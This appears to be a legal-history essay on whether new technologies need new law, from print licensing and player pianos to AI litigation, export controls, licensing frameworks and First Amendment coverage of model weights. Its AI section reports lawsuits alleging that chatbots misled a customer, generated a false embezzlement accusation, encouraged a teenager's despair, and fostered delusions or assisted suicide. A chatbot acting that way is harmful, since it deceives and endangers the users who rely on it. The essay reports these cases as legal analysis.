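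Licensing of print is the hardest case. Print spread irreversibly, yet licensing ended. The Licensing Act had protected both booksellers and censors, so its expiry in 1695 tested the case for protecting each, and only the booksellers' special rule came back. Parliament ran this test by accident, because the Act had an expiry date. Nobody has tried doing without Section 230 or broadcast licenses for long enough to learn as much.

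All three claims that held up rested on a changed fact, but so did licensing, the argument against territorial law, and the tax rule, which did not hold up. Naming a changed fact was necessary but far from sufficient. Advocates could not name one for the claims that all code is speech and that online speech deserves only a broadcaster's protection, and these two claims failed on both verdicts.

The scarcity rationale declined and the argument about borders failed because the changes they relied on did not last. But whether a change lasts is a poor guide to how long a rule based on it will survive, because courts and legislatures can be slow to notice that conditions have changed. For example, software had made tax collection much easier for large sellers well before 2018.

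These disputes give little support to the idea that new rules survive where the old law left nobody to sue. In most of them, a defendant was easy to find, such as a printer, a station, or a programmer who had asked for permission. The clearest exception was Kenneth Zeran, and judges read Section 230 as shielding the one company he could reach from his suit.

Advocates who asked for a single rule did somewhat better than those who asked for a new order, but the tax rule was narrow and ended, while a federal agency still assigns radio frequencies. The agency probably lasted because interference is hard to settle case by case. A signal can disturb listeners across several states, so a ruling between two stations leaves most of the interference in place. Courts can handle copying because it usually involves one publisher and one pirate.

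Every claim had backers who stood to gain, so self-interest doesn't distinguish the claims that held up from those that didn't. It may explain why the rules based on the claims that held up grew beyond what their original reasons justified. American copyright, for example, now generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, while the Statute of Anne allowed at most 28 years.

### Four cases outside the table

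This pattern was found in ten cases and may fit only those ten. It could be tested on player pianos, cameras, aircraft and genetic engineering, which prompted similar arguments but were not used to find it.

By 1902 Americans owned more than 70,000 player pianos, and manufacturers were making at least a million music rolls a year, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company* (1908). A roll is a sheet of paper with holes that let air into the mechanism to sound the notes. White-Smith held the copyright in two songs and sued a company that sold rolls of both. It argued that Congress had meant to protect the melody however it reached the ear. The Court defined a copy of a musical composition as a "written or printed record of it in intelligible notation". Most of the evidence was that even people who made rolls could not read them as music, so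 the Court classed them as parts of a machine. It acknowledged that manufacturers might be using songs without paying, but left that to Congress. Justice Holmes accepted the result because of earlier rulings, though he thought it gave copyright less scope than its purpose required.

The publishers' case for a new rule does well on the six questions. The old rule assumed that anyone who sold a tune sold notes that a musician could read, and recording made that assumption permanently false. Publishers had sued under existing law in England and America and lost. They knew whom to sue and wanted one addition to copyright, which they got in March 1909. The U.S. Copyright Office's *The Compulsory License Provisions of the U.S. Copyright Law* identifies the 1909 Act as the first American statute to recognize rights over mechanical reproduction.

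Congress also limited the right, partly because one manufacturer, the Aeolian Company, had signed exclusive contracts with many publishers and might have gained a monopoly. Once a copyright owner had allowed one mechanical version, anyone could make another by paying a royalty of "two cents on each such part manufactured". At the output of 1902, that would have brought all publishers together $20,000 to $30,000 a year at most. The Act also covered phonograph records, because it referred to "parts of instruments" rather than to rolls. Mostly IP History's *Player Pianos and the Origins of Compulsory Licensing* traced the license back to these events while Congress was considering the Music Modernization Act, which adapted the license to streaming in 2018.

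In 1890 Warren and Brandeis could also name a fact that had changed. A portrait had once required a sitter, and in 1888 an English court had ruled that a photographer who sold a customer's portrait on a Christmas card broke an implied promise to her. Small cameras now let strangers photograph people without making any such promise. In 1902 New York's highest court found no remedy for Abigail Roberson, whose picture a flour company had printed on about 25,000 advertisements. The state legislature created a remedy the next year, Georgia's supreme court recognized a right to privacy in 1905, and most states eventually followed. The pattern predicts this success, but only part of what Warren and Brandeis wanted survived. People can generally stop a company from using their pictures in advertisements, but they have a much harder time against newspapers, the original target, because the First Amendment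 protects reporting on matters of public concern.

Jones (2017), in *Does Technology Drive Law?*, doubts that the camera explains the new right to privacy. The Kodak of 1888 cost $25, and developing its hundred pictures cost another $10. The one-dollar Brownie appeared only in 1900, so Warren and Brandeis were partly anticipating the cheap camera. French law had already reached a similar result by a different route, the protection of dignity. In 1867 a Paris court let the novelist Alexandre Dumas withdraw his consent to the sale of photographs of himself with his mistress, although he had sold the rights. Dumas had posed for the pictures, which suggests that cheap copying strained the old law at least as much as secret photography did.

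Aircraft raised the question of who owns the sky. An old maxim gave a landowner everything above his soil, up to the heavens, which caused no trouble before people could fly. In 1926 Congress declared a public right of passage above a minimum safe height, which regulators later set at 500 feet by day for airlines. In 1942 military bombers began crossing a chicken farm near Greensboro, North Carolina, at 83 feet. About 150 frightened chickens died after flying into walls, and the owners gave up the business. In *United States v. Causby* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the maxim "has no place in the modern world", since under it every flight across the continent would expose the operator to countless trespass suits. But the Court rejected the government's argument that flights on an approved landing path could take nothing from a landowner. It held that the owner keeps as much of the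 air as he can use together with the land, and that low, frequent flights had taken part of it. The justices compared the flights to an elevated railway, which would intrude on the land even if none of its supports stood there.

This case doesn't fit the pattern on the question that had worked best. Congress didn't need to wait for landowners to ground the airlines before it acted in 1926, because the wording of the old rule clearly made long flights unlawful. Johnson and Post had reasoned the same way about websites, but Goldsmith's point about enforcement separates the two cases, since an American landowner could have sued an airline with offices and aircraft in the country.

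Genetic engineering fits the pattern worst. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from unrelated organisms, and some feared that human gut bacteria might carry tumor-virus genes out of a laboratory. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to match safety precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, issued guidelines on that basis in 1976. Members of Congress proposed legislation, but none passed.

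This claim should have failed according to the pattern, since nobody had fallen ill and the case for special rules was a forecast. The forecast was largely wrong. When government scientists put a mouse virus's DNA into laboratory bacteria and exposed mice to them, the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH repeatedly relaxed the guidelines from 1978 but never abolished them, and institutions that accept its money must still follow them. In 1986 the US government chose to regulate the products of genetic engineering mainly under existing statutes, while the European Community adopted separate laws in 1990.

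The American guidelines probably lasted because they were easy to change. NIH could loosen them as evidence arrived, and the scientists who had to follow them had asked for them. None of the six questions covers how easily officials can revise a rule, which looks like a mistake. The Licensing Act's expiry date also mattered because it gave members of Parliament a regular occasion to end the act.

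### Can a technology be exceptional?

Calo considers a technology exceptional when its spread "requires a systematic change to the law or legal institutions" to keep or adjust an existing balance of values. His test applies to technologies, whereas the table judges individual claims. His examples include the railroad, which hastened the rise of negligence as a general standard of liability, and the smallpox vaccine, which helped launch federal health agencies. He rejects a weaker test, under which any technology that seems to need some new laws is exceptional, because dozens of American states already had laws about robots in 2015. He also rejects the strong position of Johnson and Post, who wanted a separate legal order.

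Calo's definition is useful because it makes us consider what a legal change is supposed to preserve. But radio, another of his examples, supported both the claim about frequencies, which lasted, and the claim about supervising programs, which weakened over time. The creation of a radio commission also doesn't prove that radio required one, as Coase's argument for selling frequencies shows. Calo concedes that a new regulator may be unwelcome, and cites the law professor Tim Wu's description of the FCC as "among the most useful tools of domination that industry has ever invented". Piano rolls probably don't meet his definition, because a single clause dealt with them, but composers still needed that clause.

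Calo defines what is distinctive about a technology by its "essential qualities". Balkin (2015), in *The Path of Robotics Law*, objects that such qualities change as people find new uses. In 1985 people might have thought that making calls away from home was essential to the cell phone. In 1991 the internet seemed to be essentially a way to cross borders, send data cheaply and stay anonymous. By 1999 states could clearly control much of the traffic, and by 2008 the internet's most striking feature seemed to be how easily it let people organize. Balkin's objection explains well why the claim that territorial law could not govern the net failed. It applies less well to radio, where two strong stations on one channel interfere today much as they did in 1926.

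Balkin also asks why lawyers notice some features of a technology and not others. Calo emphasizes that robots can cause physical injury. Balkin replies that this stands out because American judges had restricted liability for purely economic losses from digital technology and Congress had protected online services, which left physical harm as the remaining basis for liability. He described the general problem in the title of a 2013 blog post, *Law lives through categories; technology disrupts categories*.

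Kaminski (2021) develops the point in *Technological "Disruption" of the Law's Imagined Scene*. Lawmakers have a typical situation in mind when they write a rule, and a technology can change what people in that situation are able to do. A paper magazine keeps no record of which pages someone looked at, but a web browser does. A rule written with the magazine in mind may still apply word for word but no longer protect the reader. Advocates can therefore answer the first of the six questions by describing the situation lawmakers imagined and saying what has changed.

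Jones rejects technological exceptionalism altogether. She reasons that if technology drove law, the same machine would lead to the same legal change everywhere, and it does not. Printers in China had movable type about four centuries before Gutenberg, but kept using carved woodblocks until the nineteenth century. The German state of Hesse passed a law on automated data processing in 1970, and Sweden followed in 1973. The US Congress, facing similar machines, confined its Privacy Act of 1974 to federal agencies. Jones concludes that people decide what counts as new according to their own institutions and politics, and that law shapes technology as much as technology shapes law.

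Her test is too strict to refute Calo, because legal changes meant to preserve existing values will need to differ between countries with different values. Her comparisons are more useful for judging how much of a particular rule was necessary. Section 230 is an American rule, but platforms also operate in countries that hold them responsible once they know about unlawful material. This supports the view that intermediaries needed narrower protection than Congress and the courts gave them.

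Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, lists four problems that new conduct made possible by technology can create, without trying to settle which technologies are exceptional: people may want a special law, or an old rule may be unclear, cover too much or too little, or have lost its justification. Illinois judges once treated a railroad track as a public road and later decided it was not one, and the railroad won both times. In Tennessee, a trial judge treated a divorcing couple's frozen embryos as children, the appeals court gave the couple joint control, and the state's supreme court decided that embryos were neither persons nor property. Bennett Moses doubts that careful drafting can prevent such problems, because someone writing a ban on vehicles in a park can say whether it covers roller skates but cannot provide for machines that nobody has imagined.

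Crootof and Ard, who also classify kinds of legal doubt, add that a court's analogy can become entrenched if judges don't reexamine it. Remote sellers, for example, kept the protection given to mail-order companies. Both classifications help lawmakers choose a proportionate remedy, because clarifying one definition is enough when the only problem is an unclear word. Lawmakers can't use either one to determine whether an advocate's factual claim is true.

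### Wonder, fear and legislation

Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) is the most skeptical account. He argues that people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then regulate it, and that the resulting statutes protect established firms and soon go out of date. He would leave most problems to general law, which judges develop case by case.

Print licensing fits his account well. He also recalls a Brooklyn newspaper that warned in 1899 of a "brain-rot contagion" from magazines. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile crime, and a Senate subcommittee held hearings. Publishers feared regulation and adopted a code that limited for decades what they could print.

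Dickinson's most detailed example is the elevator. In 1854 Elisha Otis stood on a raised platform, had the rope cut, and showed that his brake held. Three years later, customers of a New York store still refused to ride in its new elevator. Courts dealt with accidents under the ordinary law of negligence, and in 1880 a New York court refused to treat an elevator as a nuisance in itself. Legislatures nevertheless passed many special statutes. In many states, nobody under eighteen could operate an elevator that traveled faster than 200 feet a minute. Minnesota required licensed operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

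The operators' union had reason to like that law, so the example supports Dickinson's point about special interests, but it is weaker evidence of panic. Dickinson reports that frayed ropes had often caused accidents, and some of the statutes required safety clutches and automatic doors. Unlike courts, which usually award damages after an accident, legislatures can require such protections before anyone is hurt.

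Panic also doesn't explain the claims that survived. Booksellers in 1710 wanted protection from cheap reprints, which had little to do with fear of how the reprints might affect readers. The 1996 telecommunications law's ban on indecent material fits Dickinson's sequence of wonder, fear and legislation, and the Supreme Court soon struck it down. But Section 230 of the same law, which reduced legal liability, has lasted.

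Dickinson accepts that new technology "very often" requires legal innovation, but says judges typically need only clarify how old rules apply. He wants any further changes to be "rare, modest, and general". The 1909 music royalty meets that standard, but judges could not have created it. They had told the publishers to go to Congress, and a court deciding one lawsuit could hardly have set a two-cent price for everybody.

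### Limits of the comparison

Ten claims are a small sample for testing six questions. If the answers were random, a question with three yeses would match the three survivors exactly once in 120 tries, and the chance of at least one exact match among six such questions would be about one in twenty. But the answers were not random, because anyone coding these claims knows how they ended, and the failure of an old rule is easier to see once a legislature has replaced it. Changing a single answer would also spoil the match. For example, a reader impressed by the Chicago ruling that protected WGN could say that ordinary law was beginning to solve the problem of interference when Congress stepped in.

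The claims are also famous, and most reached a high court or a national legislature. Existing law covers many inventions without controversy, as Bennett Moses observes of the electric can opener, and some demands for special rules must have gone unrecorded. The table therefore cannot show how often novelty arguments succeed. Its rows are also not independent, since lawyers in the internet cases borrowed from the radio cases.

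Almost all the examples are English or American. A similar table for continental Europe would include the data protection laws of the 1970s and the separate rules for genetic engineering, and might contain more special rules that lasted.

Which claims count as successes also depends on when they are judged. The scarcity rationale would have counted as a success in 1970, a year after the *Red Lion* ruling. The remote sellers' tax rule would have counted as one as late as 2017, a year before it was overturned.

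## How existing law has been applied to AI, 2023 to 2026

Most claims about AI are too recent for a lasting verdict, but courts and officials have been applying existing legal categories to it since 2023. In April of that year Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices in the United States, said, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." Companies that make or use AI have sometimes agreed with her, but they have tended to do so when an old rule would protect them, and to argue that AI is new when the rule would make them pay.

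### Product or speaker?

In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could fly first and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. Before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, the airline made a novelty argument, suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". In February 2024 it ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages because a company is responsible for everything on its own website.

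Existing law was harder to apply in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users talk with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. She claimed the app was a defective product because it did not check users' ages and let characters pose as a therapist or an adult lover.

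Both sides compared the chatbot to things the law already covered. The company compared its words to songs and games, since American courts had dismissed suits by parents who blamed a death on Ozzy Osbourne's music or on Dungeons & Dragons. Garcia compared the app to any other badly designed product. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

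That line is easy to draw for an age check, which a company can add without changing what a character says, but harder for a safeguard that stops the character from encouraging despair. No appeals court has reviewed the ruling, because Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. Parents have also sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on similar theories.

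Libel law has needed less adaptation. ChatGPT generated a false statement for a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI and lost in May 2025 under ordinary libel rules. The journalist had not believed the statement, ChatGPT had displayed warnings that it made mistakes, and Walters could not show that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered a loss. Someone whose employer believed such a statement would have a better case.

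### Text that a model writes

Character Technologies did not ask Judge Conway to dismiss the case under Section 230, which protects online services from liability for other people's words, and OpenAI did not rely on it against Walters. They probably held back because the statute defines an information provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, and a company whose model composes a sentence seems at least partly responsible for it. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much during a Supreme Court argument in 2023, and Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote the law, said that year that it does not cover text composed by a company's model.

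The companies can make a continuity argument by comparing a chatbot to a search engine. In 2016 the Sixth Circuit protected Google after its results page ran together the descriptions of two unrelated court cases, which seemed to link a man named Colin O'Kroley to a crime against a child. Google's software had produced misleading text, but from other people's words. A company whose chatbot accurately quotes a web page has much the same claim to immunity, but its claim is weak if the chatbot invents an accusation of embezzlement, because nobody else provided the accusation. The claim for the summaries that search engines now write above their results falls somewhere between these two.

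OpenAI raised Section 230 in November 2025, in its answer to a suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT before his death. The Supreme Court has not decided whether Section 230 covers text a model generates. If it does not, no new rule will be necessary, because people have always been legally responsible for their own statements.

### Deceptive and unfair business

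Consumer-protection law covers a company's statements about what it sells, so regulators can enforce it without resolving whether a chatbot's output is speech. The First Amendment does not protect false advertising. The FTC took action against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000. The FTC can also object to how a business uses a tool. In December 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, after the system had falsely flagged customers as shoplifters.

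The Federal Trade Commission has been less sure how to treat tools that other people misuse. In 2024 it ordered the writing service Rytr to stop offering a feature that could generate fake customer reviews. A year later, under new leadership, it cancelled the order, reasoning that the possibility of misuse does not make a service unlawful.

The states have now brought much larger claims. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states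 on industry-wide policies.

The states argue that existing law already covers their claims, and theirs may be the easiest of the AI cases to fit into an old category. They still have to identify statements specific enough to be false. A court can test a promise that the program refuses certain requests from minors, but it usually can't test a general assurance that a company cares about safety.

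On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits used the same kind of law to ask a court to block further development of the most advanced AI models. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

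Nonprofits that sue to halt frontier AI under California's unfair-competition law are relying on an old legal category, but the remedy would be as broad as many new statutes. The law forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices and lets a judge order a company to stop. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. The state's supreme court eased that requirement in 2023, when it held that an association can count staff time it diverted to fighting the practice. AI executives' warnings are useful evidence that the danger is serious, but they also make it hard to claim that the companies hid it, so the nonprofits probably have to rely on the vaguer term "unfair". California judges can decline such cases when deciding them would mean setting complex economic policy, as ordering a halt to frontier AI would.

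### Authors and copies

In 2018 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler asked the Copyright Office to register a picture that he said his program alone had authored, and the Office refused. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) the federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Office, based on its reading of the statute as a whole. The length of a copyright usually depends on when the author dies, the author's widow or widower can inherit rights in it, and protection can depend on the author's nationality, none of which makes sense for a machine. Thaler argued that the law already treats companies as the authors of what their employees make, so it could treat him as the author of what his program made. The court answered that even in those cases a human being must first create the work. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in March 2026.

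Thaler's case was unusual because he insisted that no human had contributed, while most people who use an image generator say that they did. Jason Allen sued the Office in 2024 after it refused to register a prize-winning picture he had made by entering at least 624 prompts into Midjourney. Allen can point to an 1884 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a photographer's copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had chosen the pose, the costume and the light. The Office thinks that prompts alone give a person too little control over the result, but how much control is enough remains undecided.

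Whether developers may train models on copyrighted works has depended on fair use, an exception to copyright. Judges weigh several factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing search tool. Ross's tool did not generate text, so the ruling offers little guidance on chatbots.

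In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on whether training AI on copyrighted books was fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that it was because the training was "exceedingly transformative." He also approved of Anthropic's buying and scanning printed books, but not of its downloading more than seven million pirated copies for a permanent library. Anthropic later agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 works. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but only because the thirteen authors who sued had presented too little evidence of harm to their sales. He wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

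Alsup had compared the authors' complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write well, since the pupils may one day compete with them. Chhabria rejected the comparison because no pupil can produce countless competing books in a fraction of the time. This is a modest novelty argument, since the test already covers market harm and Chhabria needed only to point to a new cause of it. His reasoning also makes clear what evidence future plaintiffs should bring. Because the outcome depends on that evidence, novelists and writers of gardening manuals may get different answers, as a model's output can replace some kinds of book more easily than others.

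People were still filing briefs in the largest group of cases, against OpenAI and Microsoft, in the autumn of 2026. The Justice Department filed a statement on September 1. Matthew Sag, a copyright scholar at Emory University, thought the statement was mostly right and later filed his own brief.

European courts have also considered whether a trained model contains copies of the works it learned from. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty Images' photographs, because its weights, the numbers learned in training, do not store the photographs. A week later a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models did contain German song lyrics, since simple prompts made the models reproduce the words almost exactly. The rulings concern different models and different statutes, and both may be right on their own facts.

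### Is using a model abroad an export?

Export control has fitted AI worse than any other existing area of law. On the evening of June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, now required export licenses. The company had to deny them to every foreign national anywhere, including those it employed, and by midnight it had disabled both models for everyone, according to R Street. CompuServe had reacted to Bavarian prosecutors in much the same way in 1995. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific national-security reason. It restored global access on July 1. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* concluded that the United States has no clear, public process for restricting a private model.

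According to Just Security, the Commerce Department can tell a company in a private letter that a particular export needs a license, and had done so fairly often to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. But the law professor Alan Rozenshtein noted in Lawfare that nobody had used export law to control access to a model before. A rule adopted under President Biden had briefly put some model weights on the control list, and the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

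Commerce in effect made a continuity argument by treating a foreigner's use of a model as a kind of export. Its critics replied that nothing had been exported. Fable 5 runs on Anthropic's servers, so users receive answers to their questions but not the model's weights. Tech Policy Press wrote that what crosses the border is "access to capability rather than possession of technology". The rules that Daniel Bernstein fought also covered downloads, but a foreigner who downloaded a program ended up with a copy of it.

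Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares the letter with the regulations it cited. One of them covers military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, such as Russia and China, whereas the letter covered all foreigners and named no military use. The regulations treat a disclosure inside the United States as an export only when someone releases "technology" or source code to a foreign person. In 2016 Commerce explained that potential access to technology alone is not a release, and it has traditionally classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

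The best argument for Commerce is distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay responds that engineers can laboriously reconstruct ordinary software's source code from its object code, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner object code as a release. That is persuasive about the text of the rules. As policy, distillation is a real way for an ability to leave the country, but it would justify limits on customers who send suspicious numbers of questions, not a ban on every foreign student and engineer.

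Rozenshtein also suggested that a single answer could be controlled "technology" if it contained information needed to build a controlled item, but the letter named the models, not their answers. Under the current approach, a developer that gives away its weights may, oddly, face less export control than one that keeps them on its own servers, because software that its owner has published widely is generally exempt.

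A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, arguing among other things that the models are informational materials, which a separate sanctions law exempts. Commerce relented eight days later, which removed the most urgent reason for a judge to decide. Future plaintiffs will face an obstacle similar to the one Philip Karn faced, because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary judicial review. Whether remote use of a model is an export remains an open question.

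### A voluntary license

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that seemed to rule out any such control. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), states that it does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It told officials to design a "voluntary framework" for the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using secret tests of their hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners.

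Just Security argued in June that this disclaimer was unavoidable because the order named no statute that would allow compulsory licensing. But after June 12, developers knew that Commerce could act against a model overnight. On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to customers the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). A July CNBC article, reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), reported that officials were choosing which companies could use the newest models. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private releases.

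Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August without publishing it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists what outsiders could not determine in October, including which models the framework covers and whether participating developers may share models with other governments.

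"Licensing" is a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6, though it may exaggerate how firm the arrangement is, since no law obliges a developer to join. In one respect the arrangement is worse for developers than a statute would be. England's Licensing Act named the licensers, specified what they would look for, and expired unless Parliament renewed it. A developer that complies with an unpublished request has no refusal to appeal. It could sue over informal pressure, because the Supreme Court held unanimously in 2024, in a case brought by the National Rifle Association, that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech. That ruling would help only if releasing a model is speech.

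### Would the First Amendment cover weights?

Whether the First Amendment protects AI matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the answer unclear. Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare in 2024 that there is no general right to distribute weights. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Paradis (2024) argues for protection in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, relying on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court treated platforms' choices about users' posts as editorial judgment. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) adds an argument based on the public's right to receive information.

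The factors the Third Circuit listed in its ruling on files for printing guns make the question more concrete. The first is the code's technical nature, and weights are neither source code nor object code. Krause acknowledged that design files may not fit that division either, and left that issue for a case with better evidence. The gun company had described its files as "mere information stores" that do not run by themselves. The same is true of weights, which do nothing until another program loads them, but this does not help show that they express anything.

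A training procedure, not a programmer, sets a model's weights by adjusting billions of numbers until the model performs well, and most people who download the weights never look at the numbers. On these facts, releasing weights is communication from a developer to a machine, which the Second Circuit said in the DVD case is never speech. But some researchers study weights to find out how a model works, and others alter them to test an idea. They could testify about this, as cryptographers did for Bernstein, and a university laboratory that released weights with a paper explaining them would have a good claim to First Amendment coverage.

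Weights differ most from gun files on the purpose factor, because a gun file makes a printer produce a weapon while a language model produces sentences. Krause considered playing music always expressive, and by that reasoning a model that writes essays is closer to a player-piano roll than to a gun file. But the same weights can also write malicious software or operate a machine, and it is not obvious whose expression an essay is when neither the developer nor the user chose its words. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt in *Moody*, asking whether a platform that leaves its decisions to an AI tool is still expressing anything.

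The final factor, what the code communicates, helps developers least. A reader can learn almost nothing from a list of billions of numbers. If a developer says that training gave the model particular values, its published description of those values communicates them far better than the weights do.

A claim that all weights are speech would therefore probably fail in the Third Circuit, but a claim about a particular release could succeed. A company that only sells access to a model on its own servers does not distribute weights, so it would have to rely on the model's output or on its customers' right to receive that output, as Character Technologies did.

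Even if the First Amendment covers model weights, a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny to a law that restricted them because of what a model can do, as the Second Circuit did to restrictions on a program that unlocked DVDs. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Mark and Scher are more optimistic about a licensing system, provided that Congress authorizes it and the procedure protects applicants.

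Vagle recommends building speech protections into any license for weights, whether or not a court would require them. This seems sensible, because published standards and a quick decision by a judge would place little burden on the government. John Harmon of the Justice Department described nearly the same safeguards for cryptography in 1978. Outsiders cannot check whether the current framework contains any of them.

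The Supreme Court may say more about whether the First Amendment protects code if it takes a pending case over computer files for making guns. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Court to decide whether the amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". Even if the company wins on that question, an AI developer seeking the same protection for model weights will still have to show that the weights communicate something.

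## Whether advanced AI needs new frameworks

Judges have had to fit AI into laws written before it existed. Some legislators have written new ones, but many scholars and officials want them to go much further. They make six main arguments, each based on something about advanced AI that existing law supposedly cannot handle. The most general reply comes from a 1996 lecture by Judge Easterbrook, which Huddleston (2025) applies to AI and free speech in *Is AI a Horse or a Zebra*. Huddleston would accept special laws only where AI raises "truly novel questions" or where existing rules keep people from using it to express themselves.

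### What lawmakers have done

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest statute. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) traces much of it to product-safety law. The act sorts AI systems by use, bans a few uses, and will require makers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to show that the systems meet safety requirements before selling them. The first of these duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to December 2, 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, to August 2, 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

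California passed SB 53, a law on the most capable ("frontier") AI models, in September 2025. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish its plan for avoiding catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December, which requires incident reports within 72 hours. Neither state requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

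Britain has no comparable statute. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants to pursue it during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he would put international principles ahead of a British AI bill. The G20 is a sensible place to start because it includes China, India and Brazil. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) cites a United Nations report that the G7 countries had joined all the prominent AI governance initiatives it examined, while more than a hundred countries had joined none.

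### Harm that nobody could pay for

Liability restrains a company because it expects to pay for the harm it causes. The restraint weakens when the harm could exceed what the company owns, and nobody would be left to sue if the harm killed everyone. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion could spend $1 billion to remove a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The precaution is worthwhile for society because it prevents an expected loss of $5 billion. But the developer can lose at most $20 billion, so its own expected loss is only $200 million, and it saves money by skipping the precaution.

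In the 1950s, American insurers would offer only $60 million of cover for a nuclear reactor, while a government study estimated that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion in property damage. In 1957 Congress required reactor operators to carry insurance, promised $500 million of federal money on top, and capped liability at the total. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology, some of which treat such rules as a model for AI disasters.

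Like the American guidelines on genetic engineering, the nuclear rule does not fit neatly with the pattern in the older claims. Congress acted on a forecast, before the country's first full-scale civilian reactor had started up, yet the rule has lasted almost seventy years. Like the guidelines, it is also easy to revisit, since Congress first passed it for ten years and has had to renew it several times.

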